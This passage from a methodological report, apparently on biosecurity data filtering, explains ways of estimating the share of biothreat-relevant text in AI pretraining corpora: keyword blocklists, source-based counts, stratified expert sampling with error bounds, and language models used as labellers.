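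Normalisation can create further ambiguity. In the French search for obscene words by Altemir Mariñas and colleagues, three words account for most of the matches. "Péter" becomes the name "Peter" once the program removes its accent, "bitte" is also German for "please", and "con" is also Spanish for "with". Since one part of the index combined text in several European languages, many of the matches may not have been obscenities.

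Keyword searches can also miss documents that use synonyms. A beekeeping search without "apiary" or "apiculture" would miss documents that use only those words, and scientific subjects have even more variants. A virus may have a formal name, an older name, an abbreviation and several strain names, and a writer may use only one of them. Adding every variant improves recall, but each new term can also add false positives. Some relevant text has no distinctive vocabulary, such as a forum reply that explains a step in plain words and refers to the organism as "it".

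Other languages are less of a problem for DCLM, an English corpus, than for the multilingual collections many developers use. Of the 4.5 million chemical hits in Apertus, about a third were in the seven languages other than English that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched. Some of the rarest names, which are clearly connected to weapons, also had substantial counts outside English. A screen that used only English terms would miss many of these documents, and its estimate would be too low by an unknown amount.

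Errors in scanning and text extraction also cause searches to miss terms. Software that reads scanned pages can confuse similar letters, split a word at the end of a line or run two words together. One of the web documents printed by O'Brien and colleagues contains "prostaglandinsknown", where a dash seems to have dropped out between two words. The dash may have disappeared when they prepared the paper rather than in the corpus, but the same error in a corpus would make a whole-word search miss "prostaglandins". A search for any matching string of letters would find it, but would also find "hive" in "archive". Searches probably miss long technical names most often, because these contain more letters that the software could misread.

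The easiest errors to see come from the pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues found that discussion of COVID-19, especially non-technical writing about its economic and social effects, was a common source of false positives in their web data, even though they had tried to keep pandemic vocabulary off the list. Years of news coverage made specialist terms common, so a term that was a good sign of technical virology in 2015 might appear in a story about school closures in 2021. A list tested on older text can therefore have a much higher hit rate on a newer corpus, even if the share of dangerous material is the same.

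Researchers could make these errors easier to spot by publishing how many documents each term flags, with the terms replaced by categories such as "virus name" or "laboratory method". If ten broad terms produced half of the 34.5 million hits in DCLM, reading a few hundred of the documents flagged by each one would show roughly how much of the 8.42% comes from errors with those terms.

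## Counting by web domain, URL and source

A keyword search has to go through the full text of every document. Counting by source needs only a record of where each document came from, such as its URL (web address) or the dataset that supplied it. A researcher groups the documents by web domain, the part of the address that identifies the site, and counts how many are in each group. The researcher then gives every group a rate, meaning the share of its documents that are relevant, and adds up the results:

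prevalence = sum over all sources of (source's share of the corpus × rate of relevant documents within it)

Here is the calculation for a corpus with invented numbers:

| Source | Share of corpus | Rate within source | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 2% | 4% | 0.080% |
| News sites | 8% | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| Blogs and forums | 20% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| All other sites | 70% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
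| Total | 100% | | 0.097% |

A program can count the shares exactly, but the rates must be estimated, usually by having people or models read some of the documents. Small errors in the rates can change the total a lot. If the rate on all other sites were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, their contribution would rise to 0.07% and the total to 0.16%. Someone who read 1,000 documents from those sites could easily find nothing relevant at either rate.

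A simpler version leaves out the rates. The researcher assigns each group a topic and adds up the text in the groups about biology or medicine. This measures the amount of biomedical text, not the prevalence of biothreat-relevant text. None of the studies discussed here does the full calculation for biothreat-relevant text, but several provide parts of it.

### What the early tabulations found

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) contains some of the first counts by site. It ranks the sites in C4 by number of tokens. C4 is a corpus of 365 million English web pages from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The largest site was a patent search service, and the top 25 also included an encyclopaedia, several newspapers and publishers of open-access science. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) similarly lists a biomedical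 publisher among the largest sites in another web corpus.

A tabulation can also measure very small sources. Dodge and colleagues counted 58,394 pages from US military sites, about 0.016% of C4. A random sample of 10,000 pages would contain only one or two of them.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise on several corpora and found that the most common site in C4 supplied less than 0.05% of its pages. The top 25 sites therefore supply less than 1.25% in total, so a researcher who rated all of them would still know very little about the corpus. RedPajama, which combines web pages with other collections, is more concentrated. Elazar and colleagues write that one preprint server supplies over 12% of RedPajama's documents, but their chart counts tokens. Because papers are long, the server's share of documents could be much smaller.

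Most sites in a web corpus have few documents. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer in a 200-billion-token subset of Common Crawl. At one minute per site, a person could rate the large sites in about two months of full-time work, but the small ones would take over 120 years. *OmniCorpus* (2024), which describes a corpus of web pages with their images, reports a similar pattern across 16 million sites, with an average of about 137 documents per site and a median of four.

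Rates and shares from one corpus may not apply to another. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Common Crawl is not a random sample of the internet. Large crawls like it favour wikis, news sites and blogs. A site's popularity is also a poor guide to how much of a corpus it makes up, since Dodge and colleagues found little overlap between the largest sites in C4 and the most visited sites on the web.

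### Labelling pages by topic

Wettig and colleagues sorted individual pages rather than sites, because they judged that there were too many sites to be useful groups. They drew up 24 topics, such as Health and Travel, and 24 formats, such as Academic Writing and Product Page. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller model to predict its labels and ran that model over the whole 200-billion-token corpus.

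Each page gets only its most prominent topic. Health covers medicine, wellness, nutrition and veterinary science, while Science & Technology covers biology, physics, mathematics and engineering. The hospital page about gene therapy would therefore probably be in Health, and a laboratory study of the same virus in Science & Technology. Counting both topics would capture both pages, but also a great deal of unrelated text on subjects such as engineering and mathematics.

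Formats could help because Wettig and colleagues found them almost independent of topics, so combining the two gives 576 groups that carry more information than the topics alone. For example, a researcher could give academic writing about health a higher rate than health product pages.

A more recent study puts numbers on the health category. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, wanted French medical text for training language models at Doctolib, a health technology company. They ran an existing classifier with 26 topics over three French collections and kept the documents whose most likely topic was Health. They then sorted those documents into 15 finer categories, one of which was biomedical science. The table shows the shares of documents in each collection:

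| French collection | Documents | Health | Science | Biomedical science within Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 360 million | 5.3% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| PDF files | 27.3 million | 7.7% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Wikipedia | 2.57 million | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

Counting words instead of documents changes the health shares only slightly, to 6.3%, 8.1% and 1.4%.

Little of the health text is technical. Among the web pages, the largest categories were public health policy (21.9%), patient education (19.9%) and commercial promotion (14.5%). The biomedical science pages in Health made up about 0.14% of all the web pages. Huang and colleagues tested the finer classifier on 10,000 documents that a larger language model had labelled. The classifier missed 31% of the biomedical science documents but wrongly added nearly as many, so its total was almost right. These errors do little harm to a count,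 but they would matter to a developer who wanted to remove the documents.

### Why the biomedical share is only a rough ceiling

Under most of the narrower definitions, nearly every relevant document should be about biology or medicine, so prevalence should be no higher than the biomedical share. Health and Science together make up 6.4% of the French web pages, including all the physics and chemistry.

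A ceiling like this is compatible with a prevalence of 3% or of 0.003%, and the topic labels provide no evidence for one over the other. Lowering the ceiling to the 0.14% of pages labelled as biomedical science would not be safe, because relevant documents could also be among the clinical guidelines, the drug trials or the pages labelled Science. The choice of topics can change the ceiling considerably. Wikipedia's health share is 1.5%, but adding Science raises the total to 8.8%.

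Relevant documents can also fall outside both topics. A classifier might put a history of a Cold War weapons programme under government and an outbreak report under news. Under the widest definition, any text about pathogens, the two topics no longer give an upper limit, because farming, travel and business pages also mention disease.

The ceiling is more useful for checking other figures. The EleutherAI–AISI blocklist flagged 8.42% of DCLM, more than the combined share of Health and Science in the French web pages. If DCLM had the same mix of topics, about a quarter of the flagged documents would have to be about topics other than health and science. This is weak evidence, because the two corpora differ in language and DCLM's quality filter may have raised its share of scientific text. It is consistent, though, with the many false positives that O'Brien and colleagues found among pages about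 the pandemic.

### Where the removed documents came from

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the documents they removed from their annealing data by source. Their strong filter used only the blocklist, and their weak filter used the blocklist followed by the classifier. With each filter, the vast majority of removed documents were scientific papers and web pages. The rest came from Wikipedia, StackExchange, a collection of short instruction exercises and a small set of science questions and answers.

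The breakdown is a chart with a logarithmic scale and no printed counts, so readers can't get accurate rates from it. The totals still give a rough upper limit on the flag rate for scientific papers. The blocklist flagged about 8.3 million annealing documents. If it flagged web pages in the annealing data at the same 8.42% rate as in the main corpus, about 1.7 million of those documents were web pages. Even if the other 6.6 million were all scientific papers, the blocklist would have flagged only 21% of the papers in the mixture. The share of papers that is truly relevant is probably lower.

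The breakdown partly reflects the filters themselves. O'Brien and colleagues built them mostly from scientific papers and were not surprised that papers made up most of what the filters removed. If the filters are worse at recognising relevant forum posts or lecture notes, the chart understates how much relevant text those sources contain.

The two filters disagreed most about StackExchange, where most of the removed documents were probably false positives. Their agreement on papers and web pages can't have been much more than half, although O'Brien and colleagues describe it as high. Across all sources, the classifier confirmed only 53% of the documents that the blocklist flagged, and the vast majority of the flagged documents were papers and web pages. Agreement can look higher than it is on a logarithmic chart, because a bar for half as many documents can be only slightly shorter.

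In an estimate by source, the rate for StackExchange depends heavily on which filter is used. This would have little effect on the total because StackExchange makes up less than 3% of the annealing documents. An error of ten percentage points in its rate would change the total by about 0.3 points. The same error in the rate for papers, which make up 35% of the documents, would change it by 3.5 points.

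### Where the method breaks down

The formula works best when the documents within a group resemble each other, and many large sites are too varied for that. Blogging platforms supplied nearly 9% of the documents in OmniCorpus, and one platform can host blogs about baking, football and microbiology. A university's site might have lunch menus alongside doctoral theses. Researchers can sometimes split such a site by using more of the URL, since many newspapers include "sport" or "science" in theirs. But these clues can mislead. Wettig and colleagues instructed their labelling model not to rely on simple patterns such as "blog" in a URL, because organisations also post announcements under that heading.

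Labeling each document by topic works for sites that cover several subjects, but not for single documents that do. Huang and colleagues' classifier could process only the first 512 tokens of each document. That is enough for many web pages, but their PDFs averaged over 3,200 words, so the label usually depended on the opening pages. A long agricultural report with one chapter on animal viruses would probably count as agriculture.

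The estimate will also miss copies of a scientific paper if the researcher gives a high rate only to publishers, because the same paper may appear in a university archive and on a blog that reprints the abstract. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were exact duplicates, but their method would not match a paper to a copy surrounded by a blog's menu and comments.

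Some corpora lack the URLs needed to count documents by site, so Elazar and colleagues could do this for only five of their ten. A URL may also identify the company that stores a file instead of the person or organisation that wrote it. A file-sharing system was among the 25 largest sources in C4, and its name doesn't show what the files contain.

The hardest documents to count are those in sources no one would think to check. A researcher listing likely sources of technical text might start with journals and universities but miss patents, which are prominent in C4. Relevant text could also be in an exam paper on a school's site or an old discussion on a hobby forum. Documents like these fall into the large group of other sites, where the rate of relevant text is lowest and hardest to measure. To estimate that rate, someone has to read documents from the group, even though almost all of them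 will be irrelevant.

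## Sampling documents and having experts label them

A random sample includes documents from places no one would think to check. If every document has the same chance of selection, patents, hobby forums and journal articles will appear in roughly the same proportions as in the corpus. Biosecurity experts then read each sampled document and decide whether it meets the definition of relevance. The share they mark as relevant is an estimate of prevalence in the corpus.

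Expert labeling of a random sample is the reference method for checking the others because its errors are comparatively easy to measure. A keyword count, by contrast, could be wrong by a factor of ten, and researchers couldn't tell from the count alone. An estimate from labeled samples can be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative by chance or because the experts mislabel documents. Standard formulas give the likely size of the sampling error, and a second reader can find many of the labeling mistakes.

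### How many documents the experts need to read

Suppose the true prevalence is p and the experts read n documents. In 95% of samples, the estimate will be within this distance of p:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error has to be small compared with p to be useful. An error of two percentage points is acceptable in an opinion poll split 50 to 50, but it makes an estimate of 0.1% meaningless. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, criticise the many lawyers who believe that a sample of about 2,400 documents can measure any quantity well enough because it gives a margin of two points.

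A reasonable target is a relative error of 20%, which would mean an estimate between 0.08% and 0.12% when the truth is 0.1%. Setting the margin to 0.2 × p and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p, or about 96 × (1 − p) / p

| True prevalence | Documents to read | Relevant documents expected | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 95 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 96 | 1,600 |
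| 0.01% | 960,000 | 96 | 16,000 |

The experts need to find about 96 relevant documents whatever the prevalence, so they have to read more documents when relevant ones are rarer. At a prevalence of 0.01%, one person would need eight years to read the sample. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so one 100 times larger than DCLM would need a sample of about the same size.

A rougher estimate takes much less reading. For a relative error of 50%, the experts need to find only about 15 relevant documents, which means reading about 15,000 documents if the prevalence is 0.1%. That would be enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.1% from 1%, but not from 0.12%.

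### When the experts find nothing

A small sample may contain no relevant documents, giving an estimate of zero even if the true prevalence is higher. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that n random documents include no relevant ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, so if 3,000 documents contain nothing relevant, the researcher can be 95% confident that prevalence is below 0.1%.

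This is called the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 depends on the confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a more general formula, which gives a bound of about 4.6/n at 99% confidence. For 1,600 documents, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.19%, while Grossman and Cormack give 0.23%. Their figure matches a more cautious, two-sided interval, for which the bound is about 3.7/n.

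The rule also assumes that the experts recognise every relevant document they read. If they overlook half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked when a drug trial reports no side effects.

### Using keywords to reduce the reading

Stratified sampling divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. A keyword list provides an easy way to divide it. With two strata, the formula for counting by source becomes:

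prevalence = (share of corpus with hits × rate among documents with hits) + (share without hits × rate among documents without hits)

The rates come from the experts' labels, so a bad keyword list saves less work but does not bias the result, as long as the experts read documents from both strata.

The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(W₁² × p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + W₂² × p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here W is a stratum's share of the corpus, p is its rate and n is the number of documents read from it. If every document takes the same time to read, the margin is smallest when the researcher divides the reading in proportion to W × √(p × (1 − p)). This method, called Neyman allocation, assigns more reading to strata that are larger or have rates closer to 50%.

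The table applies it to an invented corpus with a prevalence of 0.1%, again aiming for a relative error of 20%:

| Stratum | Share of corpus | Rate | Contribution to prevalence | W × √(p × (1 − p)) | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hits | 10% | 0.91% | 0.091% | 0.0095 | 17,000 |
| Without hits | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.0090 | 16,000 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.100% | | 33,000 |

Simple random sampling would need 96,000 documents, so stratifying cuts the number experts must read by about two thirds. Just over half of the documents they read come from a tenth of the corpus.

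The researcher doesn't know the rates in advance, so they have to start with a small pilot sample. If the pilot finds nothing relevant among the documents without hits, the estimated rate for that stratum is zero, and Neyman allocation assigns it no further reading. Using the upper bound from the rule of three instead of zero is safer. Even the full 16,000 documents would contain only one or two relevant ones on average, and about one time in five they would contain none. The margin formula is unreliable with so few, so the researcher should report an upper bound for that stratum.

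More strata can help. Documents with exactly one keyword hit are probably more likely to be relevant than documents with none, so putting them in a separate stratum would let experts do more of their reading where the missed text is likely to be.

### How much the documents without hits could hide

Experts will find most of the relevant documents among the flagged ones, but reading only those would leave out most of the corpus. In DCLM, 91.58% of documents, or about 375 million, passed the EleutherAI–AISI blocklist.

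If experts read 3,000 of these and find nothing relevant, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% of the stratum, or about 375,000 relevant documents. That is 15 times the number of papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. To lower the bound to 10,000 documents, the experts would have to read about 113,000 and find nothing relevant.

Whether 375,000 missed documents is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the blocklist caught. Llama's labels imply that about 3.9 million flagged documents were relevant. If that is right, reading 3,000 documents is enough to show that the blocklist's recall was at least 91%. But under a much stricter definition of relevance, perhaps only one flagged document in 1,000 would be relevant, or about 35,000 in total. The same sample would then be consistent with a recall as low as 8%.

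### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when a court case requires them to hand over every relevant document from a very large collection. Software often selects the documents that people will read, and a common way to check what it missed is an elusion test. ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in this work, describes the test as taking a random sample of the documents not set aside for review or handing over. Elusion is the share of those documents that are relevant. Reading 3,000 DCLM documents that had no keyword hits would be an elusion test. ACEDS says the test has become popular partly because simple random sampling takes too much work when relevant documents are rare.

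A low elusion rate doesn't show that a search worked well, because the rate can also be low when few documents in the collection are relevant. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a search that finds none of the relevant documents in a collection where 1% are relevant. Its elusion is only 1%, although its recall is zero. Another ACEDS article warns that testing only the discarded documents can overestimate recall.

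Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend sampling every group that the process creates. Their procedure samples 400 documents that the review marked as relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. If the lawyers first used keywords to shrink the collection, it also samples 1,600 documents that the keywords excluded. An expert labels all the sampled documents, and the researcher multiplies the share of relevant documents in each group's sample by the group's size. This is the same calculation as the stratified estimate above, with more strata.

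The procedure would work for a pretraining corpus, but the result would be less reassuring because the corpus is so much larger. If experts find no relevant documents in a sample of 1,600, the upper limit on missed documents is about 2,300 in a collection of one million. For the 375 million DCLM documents without hits, the same result would give a limit of about 860,000.

Legal review also shows that people can badly overestimate how much a search has found. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident. They kept searching until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may have made the search seem more complete than it was.

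Besides random sampling, Grossman and Cormack suggest searching the discarded documents for kinds that the process might have overlooked. For DCLM, a researcher could look for virology lecture transcripts among the pages without blocklist hits. Finding some would prove that the blocklist misses relevant documents, but it wouldn't show how many.

*Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) applies a similar test to a system that extracts data from biomedical papers. A language model reads text from papers that the system's filters excluded and marks what is relevant. The system keeps adjusting the filters until it estimates that precision is 80% and at most 15% of the excluded text is relevant, or until it reaches a maximum number of filters. A 15% elusion rate may be fine for building a dataset, but for DCLM it would mean 56 million missed documents.

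### How the experts should label

Experts need written criteria before they start, including rules for documents about COVID-19, vaccines or history, and for long documents with one relevant passage. It would help to have them assign one of several grades instead of yes or no, so that the results suit both wide and narrow definitions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological content into three sets: Catastrophe Avoidance, Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) and Related Biology. These sets were designed to test whether AI models refuse the right requests, but experts could adapt them to label a corpus. Another option is the five Biosecurity Data Levels that *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) uses to categorise pathogen data.

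The experts shouldn't know which stratum a document came from. Grossman and Cormack consider it well established that this knowledge, and even the order of the documents, influences reviewers. The researcher should therefore shuffle the strata together and hide any keyword hits or classifier scores.

The labels also have to be independent of the filter. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that a recall estimate is valid only if the relevance judgements are independent of the process under test. In the EleutherAI–AISI study, Llama both chose the blocklist's terms and labelled the web documents, so the test might not reveal kinds of relevant text that Llama failed to recognise.

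#### Two readers and a referee

Two experts should label each document separately, and a third should decide the cases on which they disagree. According to Grossman and Cormack, two equally qualified legal reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time. Disagreement should be much lower in a random sample of web pages, since most are obviously irrelevant, but it could easily be that high for technical biology documents.

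Even a small error rate matters when relevant documents are rare. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.01% and an expert wrongly marks one in 1,000 irrelevant documents as relevant. The estimate will be about 0.11%, or 11 times the true value. Errors have an especially large effect among documents without keyword hits. In a sample of 3,000 from that part of DCLM, each document represents about 125,000 documents, so one mistaken label changes the estimated total by about that many.

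Having two experts read every document doubles the cost. It is cheaper to have someone with basic training in biology set aside clearly irrelevant documents, such as recipes and football reports, and have both experts read the rest. The experts would also need to check a random sample of the documents set aside, which is another elusion test.

#### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of documents that two readers label the same way. This is almost useless when relevant documents are rare, because two people who mark everything as irrelevant without reading it will agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

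kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the readers would agree if each kept their overall share of "relevant" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means the readers always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Kappa also behaves badly when relevant documents are rare. The table shows two invented readers who each recognise 90% of relevant documents and wrongly mark 1% of irrelevant ones, with independent errors:

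| Prevalence in the sample | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 50.4% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.07 |

Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.07 even though the readers are equally skilled in every row. A study that measured kappa on a sample with many relevant documents could make its labels look far more reliable than they would be on a random sample of the corpus. But the low kappa partly reflects a real problem. At a prevalence of 0.1%, more than nine in ten of the documents that each reader marks as relevant are false positives, so these readers would be a poor choice for labeling a sample with so few relevant documents.

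Kappa can also be unstable because it depends on so few documents. It is better to publish the four counts behind it: how many documents both readers marked as relevant, how many only the first marked, how many only the second marked, and how many neither marked. If both marked the same five documents and each marked another five alone, anyone can see that they disagreed about two thirds of the documents that either considered relevant.

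#### Keeping the labelled documents secure

A set of documents that experts have marked as dangerous is more useful to an attacker than the same pages scattered across the web, even if every page is already public. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered pretraining dataset out of caution. Wintermute and colleagues describe restricted access to their full set of test tasks as accepted practice in biosecurity research.

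A labelling team could work on computers without internet access, limit who can see the labels, and agree in advance whom to tell if it finds something alarming. It could publish only the number of documents in each stratum and how many the experts marked as relevant. These counts would let others recalculate the estimate, but not check the labels.

### What the two filtering studies checked

Neither of the 2025 filtering studies had experts label a sample of documents. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data because labelling it was too hard. They looked at several randomly chosen documents from each source and printed two from each of six sources. The filter had removed all of the printed documents, so they can illustrate false positives but not documents the filter missed.

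Their reason is convincing for a precise estimate, but less so for a rough one. Suppose two experts had each read 400 flagged documents and 3,000 unflagged ones, spending five minutes on each document. That would have taken about 570 hours in total, or 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. If they had found 11% of the flagged documents relevant, as Llama did, and none of the unflagged ones, the prevalence in DCLM would be between about 0.7% and 1.3%. If they had used a stricter definition and found nothing in either group, the prevalence would be below about 0.16%. Either result would be more informative than any figure now available for that corpus, although the team would have needed to find experts willing to do the reading.

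For real documents, Chen and colleagues report only their manual review of flagged samples. They don't say how many documents they read, who read them or whether any turned out to be harmless. The rule of three also applies when every document in a sample is harmful, so if they had read 100 documents and all were harmful, precision would be at least 97%. If they had read only ten, the bound would be about 74%, calculated exactly because the rule is less accurate for small samples. Neither result would show what the classifier missed, since the review covered only documents it had flagged.

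No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had biosecurity experts label a random sample of a pretraining corpus. AI developers may have done this privately, since they have the data and many employ or consult such experts. They could publish the counts without revealing their criteria or the documents, but readers would then have to trust the developers' definition of biothreat-relevant text.

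## Language models as labellers, compared with biosecurity experts

A language model can do much of the reading that makes expert labelling slow. The researcher writes a prompt with the criteria for relevance, adds the text of one document and asks for a yes or no answer. A program repeats this for every document in the sample and counts the answers. The model needs no special training, so the researcher can try a stricter definition by editing the prompt and rerunning the program. People still have to check the answers.

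A prompted model can also use context that keyword rules ignore. None of the three rules in the beekeeping example could distinguish the novel with a beekeeper in it from the farming manual with a chapter on bees. A model asked whether each document explains how to keep bees would probably label both correctly.

Labelling with a language model takes little computing for a sample but a lot for a whole corpus. O'Brien and colleagues had a model label about 75,000 documents. The item in their computing budget that seems to cover this equals 0.14% of the computing used to train their language model. At the same rate, labelling all 410 million DCLM documents would have taken nearly eight times as much computing as the training itself. They used the labels mainly as examples for training a much smaller classifier.

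### The Llama labelling run

O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, which they had also used to choose the blocklist's terms. They adjusted the prompt until it worked well on their validation documents, then ran it on a sample of DCLM documents that the blocklist had flagged. The prompt contained the redacted criteria, instructions to lean towards "relevant" for borderline text and technical COVID text, and an instruction to answer with only a 1 or a 0.

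They divided the labelled documents into three parts for building and testing their filters:

| Part | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,485 | 53,051 | 10.9% |
| Validation | 1,026 | 6,639 | 13.4% |
| Test | 1,027 | 6,637 | 13.4% |
| Total | 8,538 | 66,327 | 11.4% |

About 76% of the relevant documents went into the training part, compared with 80% of the irrelevant ones. This difference is larger than chance would explain, so O'Brien and colleagues probably divided the two groups separately. The total is therefore a better guide than any one part.

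The paper doesn't give a prevalence, but the earlier figure of just under 1% follows from these counts and the blocklist's hit rate:

8,538 / 74,865 = 11.4% of flagged documents

11.4% × 8.42% = 0.96% of the corpus

This holds only if the labelled documents were drawn at random from the flagged ones, Llama's labels are correct, and the blocklist flagged every relevant document.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the labelled documents as a sample of DCLM but don't say how they drew it. They used only 20,119 of the 24,453 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, so they may also have dropped some web documents after labelling. If they dropped irrelevant web documents more often than relevant ones, the 11.4% is too high.

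If the draw was random, sampling error is tiny. The margin of error on the 11.4% is 1.96 × √(0.114 × 0.886 / 74,865), or about 0.23 percentage points. Multiplying the resulting range by the hit rate puts the estimate for the corpus between 0.94% and 0.98%.

Labelling errors could matter far more. The equation for the flag rate also applies to a labeller, and solving it for the true share gives:

true share = (share marked relevant − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

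The table uses invented error rates to show what Llama's 11.4% could mean:

| Llama's recall | Llama's false-positive rate | True share of flagged documents | Implied share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 11.4% | 0.96% |
| 70% | 2% | 13.8% | 1.16% |
| 95% | 5% | 7.1% | 0.60% |
| 95% | 10% | 1.7% | 0.14% |

If the false-positive rate were 10%, the true figure would be about a seventh of the estimate. Labelling a million more documents would not correct the estimate, because Llama would keep making the same errors.

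O'Brien and colleagues could test how much the instruction on borderline text raises the estimate by rerunning the prompt, this time telling Llama to mark such text irrelevant. If the share fell from 11% to, say, 4%, most of the estimate would depend on that instruction. But Llama may also have missed relevant text that doesn't look like a scientific paper, since papers and rewritten papers were the only relevant documents available for adjusting the prompt.

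With the threshold set at 0.5, the study's trained classifier removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, almost exactly the share implied by Llama's labels. This match doesn't confirm that the labels are accurate, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier partly on those same labels, and it may have learned Llama's mistakes too.

The estimate also leaves out the 91.58% of documents that the blocklist did not flag. If one in 1,000 of these is relevant, they add 0.09 percentage points and the total is 1.05%. If one in 100 is relevant, the total nearly doubles to 1.88%. Llama could have labelled a sample of these documents with little extra compute, although even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have wrongly added 0.09 points to the estimate.

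### How consistently models label dual-use biology

No published study appears to have had language models and biosecurity experts label the same documents for dual-use content. The closest work on documents is *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It studied 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists share papers before peer review. The study took its search terms from US policy and the Australia Group's list, unlike the keyword studies described earlier. Searching titles and abstracts for these terms left 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.

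OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. Sharma and colleagues counted a paper as a concern if its average score was 3 or more on at least one criterion, and 232 papers met this threshold. A paper could score 3 even if its abstract reported nothing alarming, because the scoring instructions in the prompt also covered concerns that the model inferred from the design of the experiment.

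If those 1,000 papers are typical of the 2,361, and no paper without a listed term would qualify, about 1% of the bioRxiv papers meet this standard. That is almost the same as the 0.96% implied for DCLM, which is odd because, under any single definition, a collection of only biology papers should have a much higher share of relevant documents than a general web corpus. The most likely explanation is that Llama's criteria were much broader, although Llama may also have produced more false positives, and abstracts may omit details that are in the full papers.

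The scores depended heavily on the choice of model. Papers selected by keyword had an average score of 1.16 across the 17 criteria with GPT-4.1, but 0.19 with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model also from OpenAI. With the same cut-off, GPT-OSS 120B would probably have picked out far fewer papers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale human validation, so we can't tell which model's scores are closer to those experts would give.

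They also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, to measure how consistently each model scored the same paper across the three runs. For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and nine of the 17 criteria fell below 0.67, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. Two of the lowest values, 0.33 and 0.40, were for details about acquiring or weaponising dangerous agents. These criteria are among the closest to the narrowest definition of relevance, practical help to an attacker, so a model may be least reliable on the criteria developers care about most. The rarity of such details may explain part of the low consistency, as it can with kappa.

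Labelling worked better on the easy cases. A random sample of 500 of the bioRxiv papers without listed terms averaged 0.02, and 500 papers from a server that mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science averaged 0.001. This suggests that models rarely flag text on unrelated subjects as dangerous, which matters because such text makes up most of a web corpus. But a few papers could still have scored high despite the low averages, and even a few false positives matter when relevant documents are rare.

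Research on literature reviews gives some idea of how well language models might label biothreat-relevant text. Reviewers have to decide which of thousands of papers meet their criteria, and many have tried using language models to do this. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) summarises earlier work, in which models did about as well as non-experts but researchers didn't yet recommend using them alone. Performance depends heavily on how clear the criteria are, how researchers structure the prompt and whether they use a cheaper model. Biosecurity criteria are harder than most to state clearly, so models may do worse at labelling biothreat-relevant text.

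In the RAND report *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an automated grader to assess instructions that language models wrote for common biology laboratory procedures. They concluded that judging the grader's effectiveness would require a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

### How models go wrong

The refusals that Wintermute and colleagues recorded suggest that models can react more to alarming vocabulary than to what a text would let someone do. Most of those refusals came from filters that AI companies run alongside their models. In another version of the test, Wintermute and colleagues asked the systems only to judge whether each task was acceptable. For a hazardous task, an answer counted as correct if the system rejected it and gave at least one reason that a human reviewer had also given.

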